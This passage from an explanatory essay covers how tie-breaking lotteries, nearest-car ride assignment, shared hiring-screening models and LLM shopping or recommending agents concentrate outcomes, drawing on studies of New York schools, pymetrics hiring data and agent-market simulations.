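3. Ana applies to North, where she has the best number, so North keeps her and rejects Cara.
4. Cara applies to South, which keeps Ben and rejects her.
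5. Cara applies to East and gets the place.

Ben's second chance saves him from his last choice, but now nobody gets their first choice. Ana is at North and Ben is at South, and each would prefer the other's school. Averaged over all possible draws, 1.67 of the three students get their first choice when each student has one lottery number, and 1.33 do when each has a separate number for each school.

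Letting Ana and Ben swap would make both happier and hurt nobody, but a system that arranged such swaps would reward false lists. Suppose Ana really prefers East to North. If she lists the schools honestly, Ben displaces her from South and she goes to East, while Cara keeps North, her first choice. If Ana falsely lists North second, she takes North from Cara, swaps it with Ben and ends up at South. Ana's lie moves Cara from her first choice to her last. *Strategy-proofness versus Efficiency in Matching with Indifferences* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth, 2009) proves the general result that, whatever the tie-breaking rule, no strategy-proof method can make some students better off than deferred acceptance does without ever making others worse off.

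### One lottery number or many

Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth helped redesign New York's system in 2003–04. Officials wanted each student to have a separate lottery number at each programme, because they thought it fairer. The researchers compared this rule with giving each student one number for all programmes, using the lists students had submitted, and the results persuaded the city to use one number. The table gives their later figures for the 78,728 eighth-graders who applied in 2006–07, averaged over 250 simulated lotteries for each rule.

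| Result | One number | Separate numbers |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 32,105 | 29,850 |
| Second to seventh choice | 38,038 | 40,291 |
| Eighth to twelfth choice | 2,971 | 3,160 |
| No place in the main round | 5,613 | 5,427 |

Using one lottery number per student, instead of a separate number at each school, gives 2,255 more students their first choice but leaves 187 more without a place. Few additional students go unplaced, but outcomes are more unequal at both ends. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues also found that about 1,500 students could have moved to a school they preferred without making anyone worse off or violating a school's real priorities. This loss occurs because the lottery ranks students who have equal priority, and avoiding it would mean giving up strategy-proofness.

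Ashlagi, Nikzad and Romm (2019), in *Assigning more students to their top choices*, explain why using one number per student gives so many of them their first choice. If the schools have no other priorities, deferred acceptance with one number gives the same result as letting students choose in the order of their numbers. With 1,000 students, 1,000 schools of one place each and random tastes, the student who chooses in position k finds k − 1 schools full. Her first choice is still free with probability 1 − (k − 1)/1,000, which averages just over one half across all students. The last student gets the one school left, which is on average about the 500th on her list.

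With separate numbers, a student rejected by one school has a new chance to displace somebody at the next, who can then displace another. These chains push many students down their lists. Ashlagi and colleagues proved that the share of students who get one of their top few choices shrinks towards zero as the market grows. But hardly anyone does very badly. The worst-placed student's position on her list grows no faster than the square of the natural logarithm of the number of students, which is about 48 for 1,000 students. The average student does about equally well under both rules, so the choice between them is mostly about how unequal the results should be.

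The effect is smaller in practice, where students rank far fewer than 1,000 schools. In New York, where students could list at most 12 programmes, the share who got their first choice differed by about three percentage points between the two rules. Arnosti (2023), in *Lottery Design for School Choice*, allowed for lists of different lengths. Students with short lists do better with one lottery number for all schools, while those with the longest lists are more likely to get a place with a separate number for each school, because each school they add gives them another draw.

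The better tie-breaking rule also depends on how popular a school is. Ashlagi and Nikzad (2020), in *What matters in school choice tie-breaking?*, classed a New York school as popular if more students listed it first than it had places. Among students who got into these schools, giving each student one lottery number for all schools produced more equal results, and better ones at every point on the list. At the other schools, results were more equal when students had a separate number for each school. Ashlagi and Nikzad suggest using a common lottery for popular schools and separate lotteries for the rest. However, their measure of equality at popular schools covers only the students who got in and excludes those who missed out.

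Amsterdam first gave each student a separate lottery number for each school, for fairness. Two families then sued because each wanted the other's school, and the city switched to a single number for each student the following year. When Ashlagi and Nikzad simulated both methods on New York data, they found many such pairs with separate numbers, mostly at popular schools, and none with a single number. If schools have no other priorities, a single number rules out such pairs, because the student with the better number would have been admitted to the other's school.

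When a student has one lottery number for all schools, that single draw decides much more of the student's result. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues simulated New York's 2024–25 admissions for 70,807 students. Among the tenth of students with the best numbers, 1.5% got no place and 71.8% got their first choice. Among the tenth with the worst numbers, 44.1% got no place and 13.3% got their first choice. New York publishes only summary statistics, so the researchers had to generate students' lists to match them. Simulated students with poor numbers list no more schools than anyone else. Real applicants could see their numbers before they applied, and those who added safer choices would have done better than in the simulation.

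For Chile, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues had the real lists of 124,492 students. Chile uses separate lottery numbers, and the share of students who got their first choice was only 16 percentage points higher in the luckiest tenth than in the unluckiest, against 58.5 points in New York. The two systems differ in other ways, but when the researchers reran Chile's admissions with one number, results there also depended much more on the draw. The totals hardly changed, with one number raising first choices from 53.9% to 56.1% and the share of students without a place by 0.4 percentage points.

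Before the draw, all students in the same priority class have equal chances, whether each gets one lottery number for all schools or a separate number for each school. The objection to a single number is therefore that so much depends on one draw. The objection is stronger if the number is reused after the match. In 2006–07, for example, New York ran a further round for students who had no place. If officials had reused the lottery numbers, the students who were last in the main round would have been last again.

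Longer lists are one remedy. In the New York simulation, requiring every student to list at least 15 programmes would place about 4,450 more students, but about 4,300 fewer would get one of their top three choices. Much of that loss would fall on students with the worst lottery numbers. Those among them who already had a place would get, on average, about their sixth choice instead of their third.

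### Who gets the next ride

Ride-hailing software constantly breaks ties between drivers, usually by distance, and each ride it assigns determines where the driver waits for the next one. Bokányi and Hannák (2020), in *Understanding Inequalities in Ride-Hailing Services Through Simulations*, measured how much this alone can make the incomes of identical drivers diverge.

The simulated taxis move at the same constant speed on a square grid, and every driver works the same 40-hour week. Most passengers want to travel within or near the city centre. When a request comes in, the software sends the nearest free taxi within 1 km. If no taxi is available within five minutes, the passenger gives up. After a ride, the driver waits at the drop-off point. The drivers do not differ in skill, ratings or effort, so any gap in their incomes comes from where they happened to be.

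Bokányi and Hannák varied the number of taxis per square kilometre and the level of demand, which they measured as the distance passengers wanted to travel divided by the distance all the taxis could cover. At the lowest demand, the Gini coefficient of weekly income was 0.18 with 5 taxis per square kilometre, 0.32 with 15 and 0.45 with 25. For whole countries, the coefficient is usually between 0.2 and 0.4. If software instead assigned rides at random and drivers averaged 100 rides a week, the coefficient for the number of rides would be about 0.06. When demand reached 0.6, the income gaps almost disappeared, and the coefficient was 0.01 at all three densities.

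Inequality rises with density because of the nearest-car rule. A driver on the outskirts gets a ride only if no other taxi is closer to the passenger, which becomes less likely as the number of taxis grows. Drivers in the centre get rides that mostly end near the centre, so they are well placed for the next request. When there is enough demand to keep everyone busy, a driver's position hardly matters.

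The most unequal simulated conditions are plausible in real cities. In 2013, New York had about 2 to 15 taxis per square kilometre and demand between 0.2 and 0.75, so large income gaps would be likely there only in quiet hours. Barcelona had 15 to 35 taxis per square kilometre and demand between 0.15 and 0.5, which is closer to the conditions under which the simulated incomes diverged.

Income inequality also depended on the direction of traffic. When most passengers were leaving the centre, as in the evening, the coefficient was 0.45 at low demand and 0.38 at a demand of 0.6, because rides kept stranding drivers on the outskirts. Here, drivers who headed back to the centre after each ride earned almost three times as much on average as drivers who waited, and their incomes were more equal. When pick-ups and drop-offs were both concentrated in the centre, incomes were more equal if drivers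 waited. A real driver cannot easily tell which strategy is better, because only the company sees where all the requests and drivers are.

Bokányi and Hannák acknowledge these gaps would fade if the simulation ran for long enough, though that could take a long time. Chance eventually brings stranded drivers back to the centre, so by itself the nearest-car rule produces long runs of bad luck rather than lock-in. But drivers have weekly fees and bills, and some may quit before their luck changes. Bokányi and Hannák also expect feedback from ratings and from skill gained through practice to make early gaps last, but they left it out of the model, so their evidence for lasting gaps is much weaker than their evidence for gaps over a week.

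Their remedy changes only the last step of the matching, so that the software picks the driver who has earned least so far among the free taxis within 1 km. In every city layout they tried, this made incomes more equal than the nearest-car rule did. When pick-ups and drop-offs were concentrated in the same areas, incomes were also more equal than under a random choice of driver within 1 km, which does not make up for earlier bad luck. Average income did not fall, and it rose when traffic flowed outwards, because the rule gave stranded drivers work again. Passengers would wait slightly longer, but by no more than about 100 seconds, the time a simulated taxi takes to cover 1 km.

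Real drivers, unlike those in the simulation, work different hours. A rule that favours the lowest total earnings would send rides to whoever had just logged on, so a platform would need to compare earnings per hour online instead.

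## When many employers use the same model

A developer who builds a screening model for an employer usually tries many versions and keeps the most accurate, but several versions may be equally accurate and still disagree about particular applicants. The developer's choice among them then decides those applicants' results, much as a lottery would, although nobody knows that the results were arbitrary. An applicant rejected by one employer is then rejected by every other employer that uses the same model.

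### Equally accurate models that disagree

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) uses the term predictive multiplicity for tasks in which models of almost equal accuracy make conflicting predictions about the same people. Suppose an employer has records of 100 past employees in four equal groups: those with only trait A, only trait B, both traits or neither. Employees with exactly one trait did well, and the others did badly. A simple scoring model adds or subtracts points for each trait and accepts everyone above a cut-off. Such a model can be right about at most 75 of the 100. Four models reach 75, and each is wrong about a different group of 25. Any two of them disagree about 50 people, and each of the 100 is accepted by some of the four models and rejected by others.

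Marx and colleagues measure the problem in two ways. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction changes under at least one competing model, which is 100% in the example. Discrepancy is the largest share whose prediction changes when the developer switches to a single competitor, which is 50%. When two models disagree about a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, so their rate of disagreement cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. If the best model has error rate R and the developer accepts competitors with error rates up to ε higher, discrepancy is at most 2R + ε. In the example, R is 25% and ε is 0, so discrepancy is at its maximum of 50%.

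Models can also disagree widely on real data. Marx and colleagues fitted scoring models to criminal records that the news organisation ProPublica collected to examine COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. One model was only 1% less accurate than the best one but gave different predictions for more than 17% of the people. For 44%, the prediction depended on which of the models within 1% of the best was used.

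*Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) lists the decisions that can produce such differences, including the choice of features, training records, model type and starting random numbers. Those random numbers are determined by a seed, a number that has nothing to do with the applicants. Rerunning the same code on the same data with a new seed can produce a model that accepts different people. It can also change the model's group fairness scores, according to research summarised in *Same Model, Different People* (2026).

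The disagreements are most common near the cut-off and disproportionately affect people from minority groups, according to earlier work cited in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026). Better accuracy lowers the maximum possible disagreement but does not necessarily help people near the cut-off. Black and colleagues point out that more accurate models often draw a more complicated line between acceptance and rejection, so small changes in training can move more people across it. They call the result a crisis in justifiability, because an employer cannot defend a rejection by citing the model's accuracy when an equally accurate model would have accepted the applicant.

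The problem is not always severe. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) examines RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate inmates' risk of reoffending. Singh and Castillo used records of about 17,500 releases to build many simple models with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups. The models weighted the features differently but agreed about individuals much more often than the theoretical minimum. When the models disagree, they propose giving each inmate the lowest risk that any model predicts. An employer with ten vacancies cannot copy this rule, because it cannot hire everyone whom at least one model would accept.

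Arbitrary scores also matter less when people do not follow them closely. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with two models trained to predict admission to a selective American university, one on a single year of past decisions and the other on two. The models were about equally accurate but put 73.2% of 19,545 applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw. Where the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The data do not rule out an effect of about one point, which would be substantial when only 5.4% of applicants got in. The officers reviewed each application, and no score led automatically to rejection, but employers with thousands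 of applicants for one job often cannot work this way.

### From one rejection to ten

Suppose a screening model rejects 42% of applicants and everyone applies to ten employers. If the ten decisions are independent and everyone has the same chance, the probability of being rejected by all ten is 0.42¹⁰, or about 0.02%. If all ten employers use the same model, that probability is 42%.

| How the ten employers screen | Applicants who fail at all ten |
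|---|---|
| Ten independent models | 0.02% |
| Five models, each used by two employers | 1.3% |
| Two models, each used by five employers | 18% |
| One model | 42% |

The average applicant passes 5.8 of the ten screenings in every row. Sharing a model changes only how those passes are distributed. When all ten screenings use the same model, 58% of applicants pass all of them and the rest pass none.

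Some applicants rejected by all ten employers may be unsuited to all ten jobs, and any accurate model would reject them. However, half of the equally accurate models might accept a borderline applicant. Her chance at any single employer is then 50% whether the employers train separate models or share one, but sharing raises the chance that all ten reject her from about one in a thousand to one in two.

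*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) defines monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) extends the term to similar models built from shared components. It measures the effect by dividing the share of people whom every model failed by the share expected if the failures were independent. On three datasets, models with shared training data reliably failed the same people more often, and the effect was generally larger for individuals than for racial groups. Results were mixed for models built on one foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to many tasks. Training only a simple final step led to more shared failures than adjusting the whole model.

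### The pymetrics data

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studies real hiring using records from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for many employers. The records run from December 2018 to December 2022 and cover 3,372,132 applicants, 4,197,168 applications and 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The company recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. On average, 41.8% of applications received no recommendation. Recruiters were unlikely to consider these further, because a position attracted about 2,400 applications.

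Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendations, compared with 4% of those who applied to exactly ten. The 10% is more than 3,500 people, while the 4% is about 21, because only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions. Most applicants, 84%, applied only once, so they could not experience systemic rejection by this vendor.

Few of the repeat applicants were assessed by the same model twice. Only 42 models were used by more than one company, and the positions that shared them rarely had applicants in common. But pymetrics reused each person's game results for 330 days. Different models could therefore reject the same person for similar reasons, and a poor performance in the games could affect every application during that time.

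Comparing the 4% with the 0.02% in the table would greatly exaggerate the effect, because the 0.02% assumes that every position rejects 42% of its applicants. Suppose that half of the applicants apply to ten positions that each reject 60%, and the other half apply to ten that each reject 24%. The average is still 42%, but about 0.6% of the first half are rejected everywhere, and almost nobody in the second half is. The overall rate is 0.3%, about 18 times the simple calculation's result, even though every decision is independent. If everyone applied to five positions of each kind, the rate would be 0.006%, which is lower than the simple calculation's result.

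For each applicant, Bommasani and colleagues therefore multiplied the rejection rates of the positions that person had applied to, then averaged the results to get a baseline. The observed rate of systemic rejection was higher than the baseline regardless of how many positions people had applied to.

This excess shows that the decisions were correlated, but not that they were arbitrary. Ten recruiters who never met could also reject the same weak applicants, and Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' quality. They compared their results with a study in which Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. The rate of systemic rejection there matched the independent baseline. But Kline and colleagues had designed the applications to be equally appealing, so the employers had few weak applicants to agree on. The match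 may therefore reflect the design of the applications more than the employers' screening methods.

Because pymetrics could run its models again on stored game results, Bommasani and colleagues could also do a test that is impossible with human recruiters. They had the company score a random sample of people against every applicable model. The final data covered 939 people and 495 models. Nobody failed all of the models, and the least successful person passed 52, or 11%. If that person applied to 25 of the models at random, they would still have about a 6% chance of failing all 25.

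Real applicants do not apply everywhere, so the researchers limited each person to models that shared an applicant with one the person had actually faced. This raised the average number of models per person from 1.23 to 145. When people applied to random selections of these models, they needed 25 applications to bring the rate of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Passing these screenings would only have put them in the pool that a recruiter considered.

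The same data contain racial disparities. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of applications from White applicants, 56.8% from Hispanic applicants, 53.3% from Asian applicants and 52.5% from Black applicants. These gaps are too small to trigger the four-fifths rule, the usual American warning threshold for discrimination. But Bommasani and colleagues also checked each position separately, and found that 10.6% crossed the threshold for Black applicants and 5.3% for Asian applicants. Those positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants, respectively. The true figures may be higher, because about 60% of applicants had not reported their race.

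Each analysis can find a problem that the other would miss. A vendor could recommend equal shares of every racial group for every position and still reject the same individuals each time. It could also recommend a smaller share of Black applicants for every position but reject different ones each time, so that nobody was rejected everywhere. Finding the first problem requires linking each person's results across employers, and finding the second requires comparing groups within each position.

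### A better algorithm and worse hires

Sharing a model can also harm the employers. Kleinberg and Raghavan consider two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. The firms choose in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked remaining candidate. A firm can use its own recruiter's ranking or a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either recruiter.

Suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. Rankings contain random errors, and each additional pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.5 for the recruiters and 0.46 for the algorithm. The recruiters then rank the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 60%. The table shows the average value of a firm's hire.

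| | Rival uses its own recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own recruiter | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

A firm gains by using the algorithm whatever its rival does. But when both use it, each averages 1.236, slightly less than the 1.241 they would get if both relied on their recruiters. This is because the firm that hires second has to take the next name on the same list, so any mistake in the list affects both hires, whereas a separate ranking would add a second opinion. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two mild conditions, however good the recruiters are, there is some algorithm that each firm gains by using but that leaves both worse off when they share it.

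The loss in the example is less than half a percent. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) reports later work showing that if firms can freely choose between shared and independent rankings, the total value of their hires is always at least half the best possible. Manish Raghavan, who co-wrote both papers, is now more sceptical of the case against monoculture than the earlier result alone might suggest.

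### The argument from systemic exclusion

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision is not wrong in itself but becomes wrong when the same judgement shuts a person out of a whole range of opportunities. An employer who turns someone down for a silly reason does them little harm if other employers judge them afresh. Black and colleagues note that many legal scholars disagree and want protection against arbitrary algorithmic decisions even when only one employer makes them.

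*Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) develops Creel and Hellman's concern using the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's idea of a bottleneck, a decision point people must pass through to reach many opportunities. A bottleneck is severe if it affects many people and opportunities and controls access strictly. On this view, a screening model that most employers share is a problem even if it is accurate, because relying on one test magnifies the effect of its mistakes. Jain and colleagues therefore want people to be able to reach the same opportunities through several different assessments.

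Hedden and Raghavan reply that monoculture does not increase the number of people without jobs. If two firms each hire one of three candidates, one candidate is left out however the firms rank them. If the rankings are random, each candidate has a one-third chance of being left out, whether the firms share a ranking (2 of 6 possible rankings) or rank separately (12 of 36 possible pairs). A candidate rejected by one firm may also be hired by the next, because the runner-up at the first firm may be the best candidate still available at the second.

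This is a good reply to the claim that monoculture causes unemployment, but it assumes that firms work down a ranking until they have filled their jobs. pymetrics used a fixed cut-off of 0.5, and people who scored below it did not move up when others found work. If all ten employers in the earlier example screened this way, they would consider the same 58% of applicants, and the other 42% could get a job only if an employer ignored the screening. The number of jobs might stay the same, but the shared model would determine who could compete for them. Hedden and Raghavan think that passing a screening does little for someone who doesn't get the job, beyond some encouragement and interview practice.

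Their reply also depends on each person holding only one job. They concede that film award committees that shared a ranking would leave more actors with nothing, because one actor can win every award. Many allocation systems work the same way. One freelancer can take many contracts, and one seller can lead the search results of several marketplaces.

Another version of the argument is that a shared model seems to give each applicant a chance of either 0 or 1, whereas separate models give most people something in between. Hedden and Raghavan answer that separate models are just as fixed once developers have trained them, and that a shared model need not be fixed. They also consider the philosopher John Broome's view that people with equal claims to something indivisible should have equal chances of getting it, but they set it aside for hiring because applicants differ in merit. That reason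 does not apply to applicants whose merits are equal, or so nearly equal that the random seed decides between them.

Even for these applicants, sharing a model need not make the chances unequal. Before training, two equally good applicants may have the same chance under one shared model as under ten separate ones. But more depends on a single draw when the model is shared, just as it does when students get one lottery number for all schools instead of a separate number at each. Hedden and Raghavan make this comparison, and sharing can also have a benefit. In one model of the job market that they discuss, everyone who finds work under a shared ranking gets their first-choice employer, much as a single lottery number gives more students their first-choice school.

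The most serious concern about lasting inequality is that a shared model might exclude the same people every year. Hedden and Raghavan doubt this, because a decent algorithm would respond to new credentials and recent job performance. They also show that separate rankings can exclude the same person repeatedly. If two firms are each hiring one person, and one ranks the candidates A, B, C while the other ranks them C, B, A, then A and C get the jobs. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, B is left out again.

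The example shows that separate models do not guarantee turnover, but the argument from job performance is weaker. People whom every employer rejects have no recent performance to report, a problem called selective feedback. Changes in the data may also reach the model slowly, as with pymetrics's reuse of game results for 330 days.

Hedden and Raghavan themselves consider this kind of failure to learn perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. They simulated firms that hired from 100 candidates in each of 200 rounds. The firms always chose the candidates who looked best at the time and learned how every hire performed. Firms that started with separate information made better hires overall than firms that shared equally limited information, and more of the best candidates were identified. Because the firms with separate information made different mistakes, each tried people the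 others would have missed.

But when a shared model pooled the information of all the firms, its hires were clearly the best of the three arrangements, and it identified good candidates about as well as the separate firms did. This suggests that much of the harm in the simulation came from sharing limited information, not from sharing a model. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that pooling is always practical, since one employer may use a personality test and another may search social media, and a single vendor would have to collect everything. Pooling also reduces only the arbitrary part of a rating that comes from noise in the separate models. If ten employers apply the pooled rating with the same cut-off, all ten will still reject an applicant who falls just below it, unless individual firms add some randomness, as Creel proposes.

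## AI agents as buyers, judges and collaborators

When ten employers share a screening model, a recruiter still chooses among the people it lets through. Software can now make the final choice as well. Companies already offer agents that shop for customers and agents that answer enquiries for businesses, and these agents can deal with each other without a person reading the messages.

Early luck works differently when AI agents make the choices. The quirks of a thousand human shoppers largely cancel out, but copies of one model share its habits, so if the model tends to prefer a certain kind of product name, a thousand copies lean towards the same product. Agents also choose quickly. Lock-in depends on the number of choices rather than the time they take, so a market that takes a year to settle with human shoppers could settle in an afternoon with agents. Each agent's choice can also become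 input for the next one, through a sales count, a list of recommendations or a log of messages, which creates a feedback loop.

### The first offer wins

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market with agents on both sides. Each customer had an assistant agent, and each business, either a Mexican restaurant or a contractor, had a service agent. The assistant started with a request, such as certain dishes at a place with outdoor seating, and instructions to meet every requirement at the lowest price. It searched for businesses, exchanged messages with some of them, received order proposals and paid for one.

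In one test, the search returned three identical businesses, and only their order in the list varied. The strongest models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose each position about equally often. A small open model, Qwen3-4B, chose the third-listed restaurant 57% of the time and the third-listed contractor 67% of the time.

The order in which proposals arrived mattered far more. With every model, the first proposal won between 60% and 100% of the time, and the third rarely won. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first proposal every time. The effect was weakest when GPT-4.1 chose a contractor, where the first proposal won 60% of the time and the third 13%. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first usually gives a 10- to 30-fold advantage.

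The agents seem to take the first acceptable offer without comparing it with others. If the offers are equally good, this harms only the sellers who answered later. But the habit may hurt buyers too. When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from 3 to 100, the customers' total benefit (the value of the orders that met their needs, minus the prices paid) fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on a minimal reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. They suspect that when an assistant talks to more unsuitable businesses, a poor offer is more likely to arrive before a good one.

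Agents in this market kept no record of earlier purchases, so winning one order did not raise a seller's chance of winning the next. A gap between equal sellers therefore lasts only if the same firm keeps answering first. If the order of replies is random each time, like a fresh lottery for breaking ties, three equal sellers each get about a third of the orders in the long run, however strongly buyers favour the first reply. If the order never changes, like a fixed order for breaking ties, the fastest seller permanently keeps its 60% to 100% share.

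Real firms would fall in between. Suppose the first of two offers wins nine times in ten, and each firm's reply times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one second. A firm that is half a second faster on average answers first 64% of the time and gets 61% of the orders. A firm that is two seconds faster answers first 92% of the time and gets 84% of the orders. These gaps stay constant because nothing reinforces them, though they would grow if the winner spent some of its income on faster servers. The firms really do differ in speed, but the difference isn't relevant because two seconds hardly matter to someone ordering dinner.

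The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors may behave differently. But greater ability does not seem to be enough to prevent a bias toward the first offer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted practically every manipulative tactic that Bansal and colleagues tried, such as fake awards and hidden instructions, yet it was among the models with the strongest such bias.

### Agents that see what others chose

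Agents that can see earlier choices add the reinforcement that the simulated market lacked. Hashemi and colleagues measured the strength of this reinforcement in a song experiment that copied the parallel worlds of Music Lab. They ran 12,960 agents for each of 13 models, 168,480 in all. They gave each agent an invented listener's age, gender, country and favourite genres so that copies of a model would not all choose alike.

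The Gini coefficient of recommendations averaged 0.446 among agents who saw no counts, 0.706 among agents who saw the running counts beside the titles, and 0.794 when the counts also set the order of the list. The people in Music Lab started from a much lower 0.187. Their coefficient rose by 0.153 and 0.311 in the two conditions, compared with 0.260 and 0.348 for the agents.

Luck explains almost none of the 0.446, since separate groups of agents that saw no counts gave each song nearly the same share. The inequality comes from the model's preferences, which its copies share despite their different listener profiles. An agent could recommend only the four songs whose titles it had picked, so a model's copies were all unlikely to recommend a song whose title the model tended to skip. This resembles the shared screening model more than the urn model.

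Luck had a much larger effect when agents saw the counts. When the counts also ordered the list, a song's share of recommendations differed between two worlds by 2.4 percentage points on average, more than the average song's share of 2.1% (1/48). About 57% of one world's recommendations would have to go to other songs to match another world's. That figure is half the sum of the differences across all 48 songs (48 × 2.39 / 2). For two groups of agents who saw no counts, it is about 7%.

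The first 30 of the 720 agents in a world largely determined which songs became popular there. Hashemi and colleagues predicted each song's popularity in two ways. One used the song's share among agents who saw no counts, which measures its own appeal. The other used its share among the first 30 agents in the same world to predict its share among the later ones. The table gives the correlations, averaged over the 13 models, alongside the figures for Music Lab's human visitors.

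| Who chose | What they saw | Correlation with the song's own appeal | Correlation with the first 30 choosers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Counts | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| People | Counts and a sorted list | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Agents | Counts | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Agents | Counts and a sorted list | 0.47 | 0.91 |

Among people, early choices predicted later shares better than the songs' own appeal did only when the list was sorted. Among agents, early choices were the better predictor whether or not the list was sorted, for all 13 models except GPT-5 with an unsorted list. With Google's small Gemma 3 4B and a sorted list, the first 30 agents' choices predicted the later shares almost perfectly (0.998), while the songs' own appeal hardly predicted them (0.118).

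The agents' markets also did not reliably correct themselves, whereas Music Lab's mostly did. Between the first and second halves of the recommendations, the match between songs' popularity and their own appeal improved in some worlds and worsened in others, and with a sorted list the average change was close to zero. A good song that starts badly is therefore less likely to recover when agents choose.

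#### Do better models herd less?

Hashemi and colleagues found that models with higher scores on a general benchmark index followed the crowd less. With a sorted list, the rank correlation between a model's score and how far the counts shifted its choices was −0.85. Models that reason at length before they answer had about half the unpredictability (U) of the others, and with a sorted list GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people. But the sample was only 13 models, and the reasoning models were mostly the higher-scoring ones, so it is hard to tell whether reasoning or general capability matters. The reasoning models' markets were still unequal, with an average Gini coefficient of 0.528 without counts and 0.722 with a sorted list. Resisting the crowd also did not guarantee that a market recovered from a bad start.

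The comparison with people is weaker than the comparison between models. The agents read lyrics, while Music Lab's visitors heard the music. Agents recommended songs instead of downloading them, and they had to examine exactly four, about the average number visitors chose to hear. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents examine 12 songs, their choices stayed closer to the models' own preferences, but unpredictability fell only from 0.024 to 0.020.

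People and agents also respond differently to a sorted list. Even when the order was random, Music Lab's visitors favoured songs near the top, probably because few of them read all 48 titles. Most of the models chose evenly from the whole list, as the strongest models did with search results in the simulated market. Some of the human herding on a sorted list may therefore come from starting at the top, while the agents seem to respond mostly to the counts. Hashemi and colleagues say a matched experiment with people would be needed to settle how much people and agents differ.

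### Groups with meaningless names

Agents copy popularity, and Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested whether they also copy the way others treat a group. Chen divided eight agents into two groups with names such as Circle and Square, and reshuffled the names for every run so that they meant nothing. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between one member of its own group and one member of the other. A log recorded who had given what to whom. Each agent then made a series of separate decisions, with or without the log and with or without the group names.

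When agents lost nothing by giving, the name alone led them to favour their own side. With GPT-4.1 mini, it added 6.2 points to the gap between what an agent gave its own side and what it gave the other. When agents could keep points for themselves, the name added only 1.8 points. The median across the 12 models with a sizeable effect fell similarly, from about 6 points to about 2.

The log of what the agents had seen in earlier rounds mattered more. When points were at stake, it added between 3.5 and 8 points of favouritism in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, and the effect grew with the number of rounds before levelling off. Agents extended this favouritism to newcomers who had a group name but had never played. Chen then wrote the logs by hand. If the log showed the groups treating each other equally, favouritism fell to about zero. If it showed the agent's own group favouring the other group,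 the agent also favoured the other group. This happened with all 15 models.

In Chen's account, agents copy the behaviour they observe and use group names to decide whom to apply it to. A meaningless label can therefore start a lasting gap. Agents slightly favour their own group, and those who read the log of these choices favour their own group more. If the two groups are the same size, the effects cancel out. But suppose nine of twelve buying agents are Circles and three are Squares, and each places eight of its ten orders with sellers from its own group. Circle sellers then get 78 of the 120 orders, or 65%, and would keep getting that share as long as the habit lasts.

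An individual's record can outweigh group membership. When a member of the agent's own group had been stingy and an outsider generous, 11 of the 15 models favoured the outsider, while the four smallest still favoured the member of their own group.

The newest models did not start the favouritism on their own. GPT-6 Astra split its points evenly in 590 of 592 replies, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 also divided them about equally. But Astra responded strongly to a handwritten log in which each group favoured its own. A market of such agents might stay fair if it started fair, but it could also continue an older pattern in its records.

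The size of these effects also depends on wording. Rewriting the instructions in plain prose removed the log's effect in GPT-4.1 mini, which fell from 3.8 points to −0.1, but the effect persisted through every rewording in the nine stronger models. Fragile results are common in this field. According to Chen, a systematic audit found that most collective effects reported in societies of language-model agents vanish or reverse under proper controls. Chen also cites Zhou and colleagues, who found that 90% of studies of such societies break at least one principle of valid design.

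### Choosing whom to work with

Controls are especially hard to design when agents choose their own collaborators, because the researchers have to decide who meets whom. In Zhang and Krishnamurthy's experiment, each network began with four agents, two of each type, and grew in steps. At each step, the software proposed pairs of agents. In each pair, one agent sent a message, and the other decided how much text, conversation and reasoning effort to devote to the connection.

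When the two types of agent were a larger and a smaller model of the same family, the larger one usually became more central. Zhang and Krishnamurthy then ran every agent on the same model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and varied only the instructions. Agents told to explain became more central than agents told to verify, and in debates proponents became more central than opponents. This usually held even when the verifiers and opponents ran on a stronger model.

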